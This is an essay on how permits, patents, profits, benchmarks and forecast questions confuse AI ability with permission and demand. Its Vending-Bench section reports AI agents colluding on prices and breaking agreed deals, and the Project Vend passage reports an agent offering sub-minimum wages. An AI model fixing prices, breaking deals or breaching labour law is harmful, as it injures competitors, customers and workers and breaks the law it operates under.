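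New York's refusal is an imperfect experiment because a good driving record in Phoenix doesn't guarantee one in Manhattan, which has more pedestrians and double-parked vans, and much more snow. San Francisco provides a better test because the streets stayed the same. Waymo could give the public driverless rides there but could not charge for them until 10 August 2023, when the California Public Utilities Commission voted to allow fares at any hour. Waymo's revenue from driverless rides in the city then rose from zero, although the vote had not changed how well the cars drove.

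A permit also depends on more than driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, to give the police a plan for dealing with their cars, and to maintain a communication link with each vehicle. Each company tested its own cars and certified that they were ready, without a driving test set by the state.

### One inventor, several patent offices

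Patent law provides an even clearer case, because offices around the world considered the same inventions and the same AI system. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, says that his system DABUS invented both a flashing emergency light and a food container with an unusual surface. Starting in 2018, he filed patent applications that named DABUS as the sole inventor.

| Jurisdiction | Year | Outcome |
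|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2021 | The patent office granted a patent. |
| Australia | 2021–22 | One judge accepted DABUS as an inventor; five judges reversed the ruling on appeal. |
| European Patent Office | 2021 | The appeal board refused the applications. |
| United States | 2022 | The appeals court ruled that inventors must be people. |
| United Kingdom | 2023 | The Supreme Court ruled that inventors must be people. |
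| Germany | 2024 | The highest civil court rejected DABUS as inventor, but allowed an application naming Thaler, with a note that he had prompted DABUS. |

None of these decisions tested DABUS's ability. South Africa's patent office checks the paperwork but not whether an invention is new, so its grant is hardly evidence that DABUS invented anything worth patenting. British officials accepted Thaler's account of how DABUS had made the inventions but refused the applications because the statute requires an inventor to be a person, so they would have refused a far more capable system too. In Australia, DABUS qualified as an inventor for about nine months, between the first ruling and the appeal.

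Companies have adapted by naming people as inventors. Insilico's press releases describe rentosertib as an AI-designed molecule, but its two American patents on the drug list only human inventors, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *An AI Designed Drug Enters Phase III*. Steptoe explains that the US Patent Office's November 2025 guidance treats AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors". Under that guidance, the test is whether a person had a definite idea of everything the patent claims. Insilico's general counsel, Joanna Wang, has written that the software produced many candidate molecules and that choosing among them required "significant human expertise".

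The company has opposite incentives in its press release and its patent. Investors reward a large role for AI, but in a dispute that role could put the patent at risk. An American court ruled in April 2026 that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can correct the list. If a court found that AI had conceived the molecule, the company could not add the AI as an inventor and might have no person to add instead. Steptoe takes no position on whether Insilico's patents have this problem, and no court has decided how much of a molecule a person must conceive. While that uncertainty lasts, a count of patents that name an AI will be close to zero however much AI contributes, and companies will tend to emphasise the human part when they describe their inventions.

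### What the gatekeepers find

Drug trials have exposed failures that computer models missed, several of which IntuitionLabs lists. BEN-2293, from the British company BenevolentAI, missed its effectiveness goals in 2023. In January 2020, DSP-1181 became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but its developers dropped it two years later. In August 2025, the software company Schrödinger halted work on SGR-2921 after the treatment had caused two deaths. Schrödinger's simulations had also helped Nimbus find zasocitinib, which beat its rival. The two drugs came from a similar approach to design, and it took human trials to reveal how differently they would perform.

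Failures also show up on public roads. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Waymo kept its permits in the same city under the same regulator. Because a company can lose its permit for bad driving, having one is some evidence of how well its cars drive.

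A self-driving system can have a good crash record and still have a fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 cases, none of which added an injury to the crash statistics. Some happened after Waymo had tried to fix the problem with an update.

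These cases justify requiring a trial or a permit, but not every requirement. Epstein and Niazi propose that regulators state which uncertainty each demand for evidence is meant to resolve. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, laboratory analysis can sometimes resolve it, and another trial of effectiveness may add little. For a drug aimed at an untested target, they argue, no algorithm's prediction, however confident, can replace a trial in patients. Rentosertib is clearly such a drug, since nobody yet knows whether blocking TNIK slows lung scarring over a year. New York's requirement for a person at the wheel is harder to defend this way, because no crash record, however good, would satisfy it. Legislators may have reasons to keep it that are unrelated to how well the car drives, such as protecting taxi drivers' jobs.

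## Do profits, sales and accepted work measure capability?

Waymo earned nothing from driverless rides in San Francisco until regulators let it charge fares, however well its cars drove. Revenue is still a popular measure of AI because customers have little reason to spend money on useless work. *AGI*, a note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, separates definitions of AGI based on what a system can do from those based on its economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy.

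The definition in OpenAI's charter falls between the two, since it is based on what systems can do but covers only "economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that a capable system may never realise its value for legal or social reasons. They also doubt that economic value covers everything people mean by intelligence, since creativity and emotional intelligence often have no clear price.

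### The $100 billion clause

For years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, one of its main investors, included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed a more definite test than the one in OpenAI's charter. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on their 2023 agreement, which counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

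The words "ability to generate" formally make this a test of capability, like asking whether a song is "good enough" for the Top 40. But to apply it, the companies would have had to wait for the profits or argue over a forecast of them. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then made $20 billion in profit each year, the total would not reach $100 billion until the end of 2033, even if the technology had become good enough years earlier.

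Profits also depend on who else has the technology. Suppose a system can do $1,000 worth of legal work using $100 of computing. A company with the only such system could charge nearly $1,000 and keep most of it. If three companies had equally good systems, competition could push the price down toward $100, and clients would get nearly all the benefit. Each system would be just as capable but far less profitable.

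In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). A panel can examine a system directly, without waiting for its sales. But a lot of money still depended on the verdict, because OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The panel's role in these payments lasted six months. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concludes that the AGI clause is gone. The companies have replaced a milestone that was hard to verify with dates that are easy to verify.

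### From $100,000 to $1 million

*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed a much smaller sum. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts, so the AI wouldn't fail just because a bank refuses to open accounts for software.

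Few good merchants multiply their money by ten in a few months, so a system that turned $100,000 into $150,000 might be excellent at business and still miss the pass mark. A mediocre system, however, could pass if one of its products happened to become fashionable, especially if thousands of people tried the test and only the winner made the news.

Morris and colleagues liked the test's emphasis on a complex task that people value, but warned that an AI told to pursue only profit might do so in harmful ways. Suleyman shared some of this worry, and thought there should be a discussion and probably a pause before anyone allowed such a system to operate freely. A capable system could therefore miss this milestone because its developer was too cautious to run the test.

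### A shop in an office

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, tried a more modest version in early 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

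A loss could come from bad decisions, unwilling customers, unreliable suppliers or restrictive rules. An observer can separate these causes by asking, for each incident, whether a competent person in the same job would have done better. The first three incidents below come from that month, and the last two from a second phase later in 2025.

| Incident | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The agent only promised to keep the request in mind. | the agent's decision |
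| The agent sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. | the agent's decision, encouraged by joking customers |
| The agent charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that had it for free. | weak demand, which the agent ignored |
| The agent had to check with a person before every purchase. | Anthropic's rule |
| The agent tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. | the agent's decision, since the law binds human managers too |

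The agent itself caused most of the damage in the first month, and the steepest loss came from the metal cubes. But its customers worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make it misbehave, so the results may understate how well it would have done with ordinary customers.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the company switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. These changes suggest that much of the earlier failure came from the model and its tools, not from a lack of demand. However, staff had also grown tired of pressing for discounts by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

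The improved agent still had serious weaknesses. It and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to agree a price for onions months before delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Futurism reported that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the set-up, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

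### Sales from curiosity

In 2026 Andon Labs opened businesses to the public. For its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, it gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease and $100,000, the sum Suleyman had proposed. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that the founders signed the lease themselves. Andon Labs also employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), so Luna can't cut wages to make a profit.

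Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages human baristas, looks more or less successful depending on the financial measure used. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported more than $4,000 of revenue in the first 14 days. An Associated Press story about the same café, in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), described an agent struggling to make a profit. Sales since mid-April had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. A café can increase its revenue by spending more than it earns, so revenue alone is weak evidence of good management.

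Some of the café's sales depend on the manager being an AI. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that when a visitor asked what Mona wanted for the café, the agent described a place where people come for the novelty of an AI-run business. One startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. A human manager of an equally ordinary café would probably get fewer such offers. The novelty makes Mona look more capable than it is, which is the opposite of the effect that the office customers' tricks had on the first agent.

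Mona's bad decisions are easier to identify. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. No customer or regulator caused that mistake. Mona's application for outdoor seating involved both a rule and a mistake. The agent could apply because the police website didn't require BankID, the electronic identity Swedes use for many official services. But it included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

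### The same business in simulation

A simulation can give every model the same customers, suppliers and rules. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* summarizes a test by Andon Labs in which each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

Models start with $500. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, according to Futurism. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. Because each model faced the same market, these differences are much better evidence of ability than a difference in earnings between two real shops on different streets. All three balances are well below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy could earn.

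Competition changes how much the same model earns, even in a simulation. In a July version with three rival machines, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400. Claude Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, roughly 37% less than it averaged when trading alone. The models also began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Price-fixing is illegal for real American companies, so a high balance may partly measure a model's willingness to do things that would be prosecuted outside the simulation.

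Anthropic's *Project Deal* varied the agent while keeping real goods and real owners. Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings in four parallel markets, without human intervention once trading began. Everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the markets, while some people in the other two got a weaker model. Agents based on the stronger model tended to get better prices. Since both kinds of agent traded in the same market, a general shortage of buyers can't explain the difference.

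### What maintainers and clients notice

So far, customers and markets have mostly made AI capability harder to measure. There is still a good case for keeping them in milestones, because people who need a piece of work often notice faults that automatic scoring misses.

Software provides the clearest evidence. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified asks AI systems to fix problems in real software projects and accepts any change that passes the project's automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports that four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Some changes broke other code, some were badly written, and some did not properly solve the problem.

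The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR treated 68% as a perfect score. The agents could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would, so the result applies to first drafts. An earlier METR study, from August 2025, found an even wider gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of the changes that METR reviewed was ready to merge.

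In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark that grades an AI-written change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Tests like this use maintainers' knowledge without giving them a veto, so even a project that bans AI contributions can provide the standard for judging AI-written changes.

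The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on freelance work. It consists of 240 projects that people had completed for pay, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and video games. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the original freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. Those systems are now a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in December 2026.

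OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) gave a very different impression at about the same time. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0%.

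AI matched professionals nearly half the time on *GDPval* and almost never on the freelance projects, probably because the tasks were so different. Prejudice or weak demand is an unlikely explanation, since both tests used human judges and neither required anyone to buy the work. *GDPval* mostly requires documents, slides and spreadsheets, and supplies the necessary background. Many of the freelance projects need several kinds of file that fit together, and a client can't use an animation whose sound is missing. An average over "economically valuable work" therefore depends heavily on which work the test includes.

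The freelance projects have more ecological validity, meaning that they more closely resemble real tasks that people value, because someone had paid for them. But both tests omit part of the job. A good freelancer asks what the client meant, shows a draft and makes changes. A test that gives the AI one attempt and a fixed brief can fail to show whether it is able to do these things.

### Why use lags behind ability

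Use of AI at work has not kept up with scores like these. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people were using Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94% and the observed share 33%. A model could also help authorise repeat prescriptions, but the researchers had not seen anyone use Claude for that. The observed share excludes work done with rival systems, so it probably understates overall AI use.

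Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect such gaps to close slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners had to redesign whole buildings and reorganise the work. They also think benchmarks exaggerate usefulness. A high score on the bar exam is weak evidence that a system can practise law, because legal work is different from answering exam questions. A program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its inputs. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

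Slow adoption can therefore result from weaknesses that benchmarks missed or from obstacles unrelated to ability. The two can also reinforce each other. A company may need to run a system in ordinary conditions to find out where it fails, so delaying deployment also delays improvement.

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further and argues that companies' modest spending on AI shows that the systems still lack important abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job. He reasons that systems with the full abilities of a human employee would spread very fast, because they could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes, and an employer could copy a system that had already proved itself instead of taking the risk of hiring a stranger.

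*The Deployment Wall* makes nearly the opposite diagnosis, blaming organisations rather than models. It cites research from MIT's Project NANDA, which found that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss. That figure alone doesn't show which is at fault, because a pilot may fail if nobody connects the model to the company's records, or if the model makes too many mistakes once connected. The paper's author works for an IT services company and offers no new data on which is more common.

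The paper concedes that model quality may matter more in very small organisations with simple data and few legal duties, which suggests a useful comparison. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about organisational barriers, such firms should adopt a given model much sooner than banks and hospitals. If Patel is right, they should also wait for a better model, then adopt it quickly without much reorganisation.

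The answer probably depends on the task. More capable agents could themselves remove many practical obstacles in office work, so the gap there may close faster than the electricity comparison implies. But no agent can give itself legal authority to approve a prescription.

### What if the judge thought a person had done it?

To tell whether a gatekeeper judged the work or its origin, it helps to ask whether they would have decided differently if they had believed a person did it. A maintainer who rejects a change because it breaks another part of the program would reject the same change from a colleague, so the rejection is evidence about the AI's ability. But if a chart compiler removes a song only because a machine sang it, they would restore it on learning that the singer was human, so the removal is not evidence about the music.

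The same question applies to successes. The Stockholm café's pastry sponsor might have lost interest if told that an ordinary manager ran the place, so the $317 is poor evidence of business skill. An expert who prefers an AI's legal brief in a blind comparison doesn't know that an AI wrote it, so that can't explain the preference. Researchers can answer the question directly by showing people the same work under different labels, as the experiments with poems and stories did.

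Sometimes a judge has a sensible reason to care who did the work. A maintainer can't check every consequence of a long code change, and may trust a colleague who has been reliable for years and will be there to fix it next month. If the maintainer rejects the change after learning that an unfamiliar AI agent wrote it, the reason may not be prejudice. In that case, the decision reflects the AI's lack of a track record as well as the code, and a longer trial would test its ability better than submitting the code under a different label.

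Even consistent results can reflect circumstances rather than ability. Office workers with free Coke Zero in the next fridge won't pay $3 for a can, whoever runs the shop. To judge ability from profits and sales, an observer also has to compare the AI's results with how a competent person would have done with the same money, customers and suppliers. If that person would have lost money too, the AI's loss is no evidence that it is a bad shopkeeper. But a competent person would have sold the six cans for $100, so missing that sale does count against the AI.

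## How do these milestones distort forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters who are asked when AI will be able to do something, but answer with when it will be used, can be wrong by decades. This mistake may help to explain a 69-year gap between two forecasts in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore adoption. The two earlier surveys in the series found similar gaps.

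| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point out several differences between the two sets of questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not about tasks.

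Other respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, also mistakenly describes the 2116 estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of that review, but the researchers who checked it left the error in.

A rough calculation suggests that this misreading would struggle to explain the whole gap. The forecast for tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Both points fit a simple curve in which the remaining doubt halves every 24 years:

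$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/24},$$

where $t$ is the number of years after 2023. Suppose the people who answered about occupations had the same view of ability, but a third of them thought society would never hand over every job. The surveyors averaged everyone's curves, so the average would reach 50% only when the other two thirds of respondents reached 75%, in 2071. To push the date to 2116, about 46% of respondents would have had to answer "never". That would be a lot of people ignoring an instruction in the question.

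The format of a question alone can also change forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% date 17 years away, while the second group put it 34 years away.

### Late forecasts of ability itself

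One of the survey's 39 tasks was to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, "without more input from humans". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 27 years, by about 2050. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than three years after the survey. If the forecast for this task followed the same kind of curve as the one for all tasks, respondents gave roughly a 7% chance of a solution that soon.

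OpenAI's proof seems to meet the survey's condition, since AI agents found it once the company had given them the problem. The proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge does not, because two mathematicians worked on it throughout. But the condition doesn't address help a model receives before it starts work on the problem. If the pair's drafts had influenced OpenAI's model through its training data, respondents could reasonably disagree about whether the system had received human input.

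In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported forecasts for an easier version, in which a joint effort by people and AI would count. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. This happened within a year, 14 years before the deadline. That doesn't prove the 60% forecast wrong, but it suggests that the experts didn't expect such fast progress.

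Neither question required a journal to publish the proof or the Clay Mathematics Institute to award a prize, so gatekeepers can't explain why the event came so early. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is a similar case, with AI systems reaching gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which runs Murphy and colleagues' panel.

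Mathematics may be especially hard to forecast. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) observes that nobody quite knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. Von Hippel, a former physicist, therefore challenged AI companies to do a calculation that researchers understood in principle but found too laborious. Claude did it within about a month. In the 2023 survey, respondents named occupations they expected to be among the last that machines would take over, and computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers.

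Forecasters can expect a success too early and the ability it depends on too late. Someone who underestimates both AI's progress in music and the chart compilers' resistance might still get the date of the first AI hit right, because the two errors can offset each other.

### The odds of an AI song in the top 20

*Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, is a current example of a forecast that mixes ability with permission and demand. It resolves yes if an AI-created song reaches the top 20 of the Billboard Hot 100 before 2027. On 6 August 2026, 911 people had taken part and the forecast probability was 26%, which had moved four points in a week.

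Metaculus lists six pieces of news beside the forecast and labels each one as raising or lowering the chance.

| News | Effect on the chance | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI generated half of Spotify's "Viral 50 – Sweden" | raises | listeners' taste |
| 50–60% of listeners aged 18–44 report 2.5–3 hours of AI music a week | raises | listeners' taste |
| AI songs reached the middle of the Hot 100 in 2025 | raises | earlier chart success |
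| Xania Monet got a $3 million record deal | raises | the record industry's interest |
| Billboard blocked an AI song from the Hot 100 | lowers | chart policy |
| YouTube announced that it would withdraw its data from Billboard's charts | lowers | how Billboard counts plays |

Of the six, the popularity figures and earlier hits are indirect evidence that AI systems have become better at making songs, but none is a direct test. YouTube's decision is unrelated to that ability, though it could keep a song that is popular mainly on YouTube out of the top 20.

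Readers also can't tell from the 26% what forecasters think of the technology. One person might be certain that AI can make a top-20 song and give it a 26% chance of getting past the chart's rules, the radio stations and the public. Another might give AI a 52% chance of being good enough and, if it is, a 50% chance of getting past those obstacles. Both would forecast 26%, despite disagreeing about what AI can do and how hard the obstacles are.

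The deadline also makes changes in the forecast misleading. On 6 August, 21 weeks of the year remained. If the chance of a hit stayed the same each week, a forecast of 26% would fall to about 5% by 5 December without any bad news. Someone who saw only the graph could think the decline reflected disappointment with AI music.

Other sites use different tests, and Improve the News' *Will an AI-Generated Song Chart on the Billboard Hot 100 Before 2027?* collects several of their odds. In mid-May 2026, bettors on the exchange Kalshi put the chance that an AI song would appear anywhere on the Hot 100 during the year at 45.4%. On 1 June, bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance that one would reach number one by the end of the year at 13%.

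The sites also define an AI song differently. Kalshi's version of the question for 2025 accepted a song that was "at least partially AI-generated", according to PredictMarketCap's *Will an AI generated song be on the Billboard Hot 100?*. That would probably cover "I Run", in which software altered a man's singing. Manifold's *Will a fully AI-generated song reach Billboard Top 10 by 2027?* rules out any human singing, songwriting or production. The Swedish hit and the Australian cover of "Like a Prayer" would not qualify, because people wrote the songs or helped to produce them.

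### "Able to", "of the calibre of" and "awarded"

Recent forecasts about AI in general differ in similar ways. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The system must also be "commercially available", so one that a laboratory keeps to itself would not count. For example, OpenAI had not released the system that produced its Navier–Stokes proof.

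The question adds another gatekeeper, because the answer is yes only if more than half of the panel's members agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. If the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' overall probability would reach 50% around 2057, when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%.

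That is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for machines that can do every task. Yet the 2023 milestone is technically harder, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The two groups of experts may disagree, but requiring a commercial release and the panel's agreement could also have pushed the later date back.

Anthropic's survey asked what AI would be able to do, without requiring gatekeepers to approve the work or markets to adopt it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a "Nobel-level discovery" by 2030. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, adds that the surveyors polled 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August. They asked when AI could technically do the work, whether or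 not companies would use it, and asked about adoption separately. When they polled the public again in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

The question excluded gatekeepers, so different assumptions about them can't easily explain a gap of 52 percentage points. The two groups also largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they seem to disagree about how fast it will improve. Staff see new models early, but they also work for a company that benefits from high expectations. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the public could answer "don't know", and the surveyors left those answers out.

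Someone has to judge whether work is "prize-caliber", but it need not be the prize's official judges. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, sets out the terms of a bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks are to write "Pulitzer-caliber" books, write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and make "Nobel-caliber" discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

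A panel of judges will decide, which may take months, and no publisher, film studio or prize committee has to be involved. Marcus and Brundage say they want to test technical feasibility with modest resources, which they put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task therefore doesn't fail just because nobody saw a commercial reason to build a system for it.

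The judges' idea of "calibre" could still decide the bet. If they reject all three prize-level tasks, Brundage loses even if AI completes the other seven. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense only if he was about 91% confident of winning. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. That forecast is nearly two years old, so it is a poor guide to his current chances.

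| Forecast | What has to happen | Who decides | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines could do every task | nobody | 50% by 2047 |
| Sacher and colleagues, August 2026 | AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery | nobody | expected by 2030 by 39% of adults and 91% of staff |
| Marcus and Brundage | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | agreed judges | 17% in January 2025 |
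| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI is on sale | a majority of the panel | 80% by 2100 |
| Metaculus, August 2026 | An AI-created song reaches the top 20 before 2027 | Billboard and the public | 26% |

The date when a milestone is reached depends on how it is worded. Suppose an AI system works out the cause of a serious disease in 2029. A forecast that AI would be "able to" make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would be correct, though nobody may know it yet. Judges asked whether the discovery is "Nobel-caliber" might wait until other laboratories have repeated the experiments, perhaps in 2031. AlphaFold 2's developers received their Nobel Prize four years after the system showed what it could do, and a similar delay would put the award in 2033. The prize would also go to people, so the milestone of "an AI" winning one might still not be met.

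### How resolution criteria go wrong

One well-known fault of resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether an event has happened, is ambiguity. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, includes the question of when "the first 10k Level 5 self-driving car" will be sold. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. "10k" could mean a price of $10,000 or the ten-thousandth car, and those sales might be many years apart.

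The reason for including that question also confuses a sale with an ability. The list treats the sale as a test case, since a field that can't build cars that drive as well as people in all circumstances probably can't build an AI that could destroy the world. But a car could drive that well and still be too expensive, illegal or unwanted. If nobody sells one by 2035, regulators or buyers may be the cause, so it would be a mistake to feel safer because of it.

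Forecasting questions with underspecified criteria don't cover every possible outcome. ARIA can remove a song from the Australian charts retrospectively, so a question about an AI hit there should specify whether a removed song still counts. A worse case is the Manifold question about a fully AI-made top-ten song, which has a written deadline of the end of 2026 even though two of its four possible answers cover 2027. The four probabilities add up to 100%, so none is assigned to the outcome in which no such song charts in either year.

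The same Manifold market put the chance of a fully AI-made song reaching the top ten during 2026 at 32%. Metaculus put the chance of any AI-created song reaching the top 20 at only 26%, even though that is an easier test to pass. Very little play money was at stake on Manifold, so hardly anyone had a reason to correct the odds.

Professional surveys can have similar faults. The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey* objects that the institute offered its panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, without a "none of these" option. Someone who expected progress slower than the slow scenario had to pick an answer they thought was false.

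Readers also found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had handled a question whose outcome depends on what its panel's members will later say. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it revised its report. On such a question, a panellist who is certain that progress will fall halfway between "moderate" and "rapid" might predict that half the panel will choose each. Reporting that answer as a 50% chance of rapid progress would make a confident forecast look uncertain.

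Events can also meet a question's criteria in a way its writer didn't intend. A few thousand paid downloads were enough for "Walk My Walk" to meet the criteria of "Will an AI song top a Billboard chart?", a question that seems meant to test whether AI can make popular music. Conversely, a copyright dispute can keep a popular song off a chart. A writer can reduce the first problem by naming a harder chart, such as the Hot 100, but the question then depends even more on Billboard's rules and the public's taste.

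### Why forecasters still use charts and prizes

Despite these faults, public events have a great advantage for forecasters because anyone can check the outcome. Billboard publishes its chart every week, and two people who disagree about AI will still agree on which song was number 20. Forecasters need such outcomes to measure their accuracy. According to the RAND review, the field has too few settled forecasts to do this.

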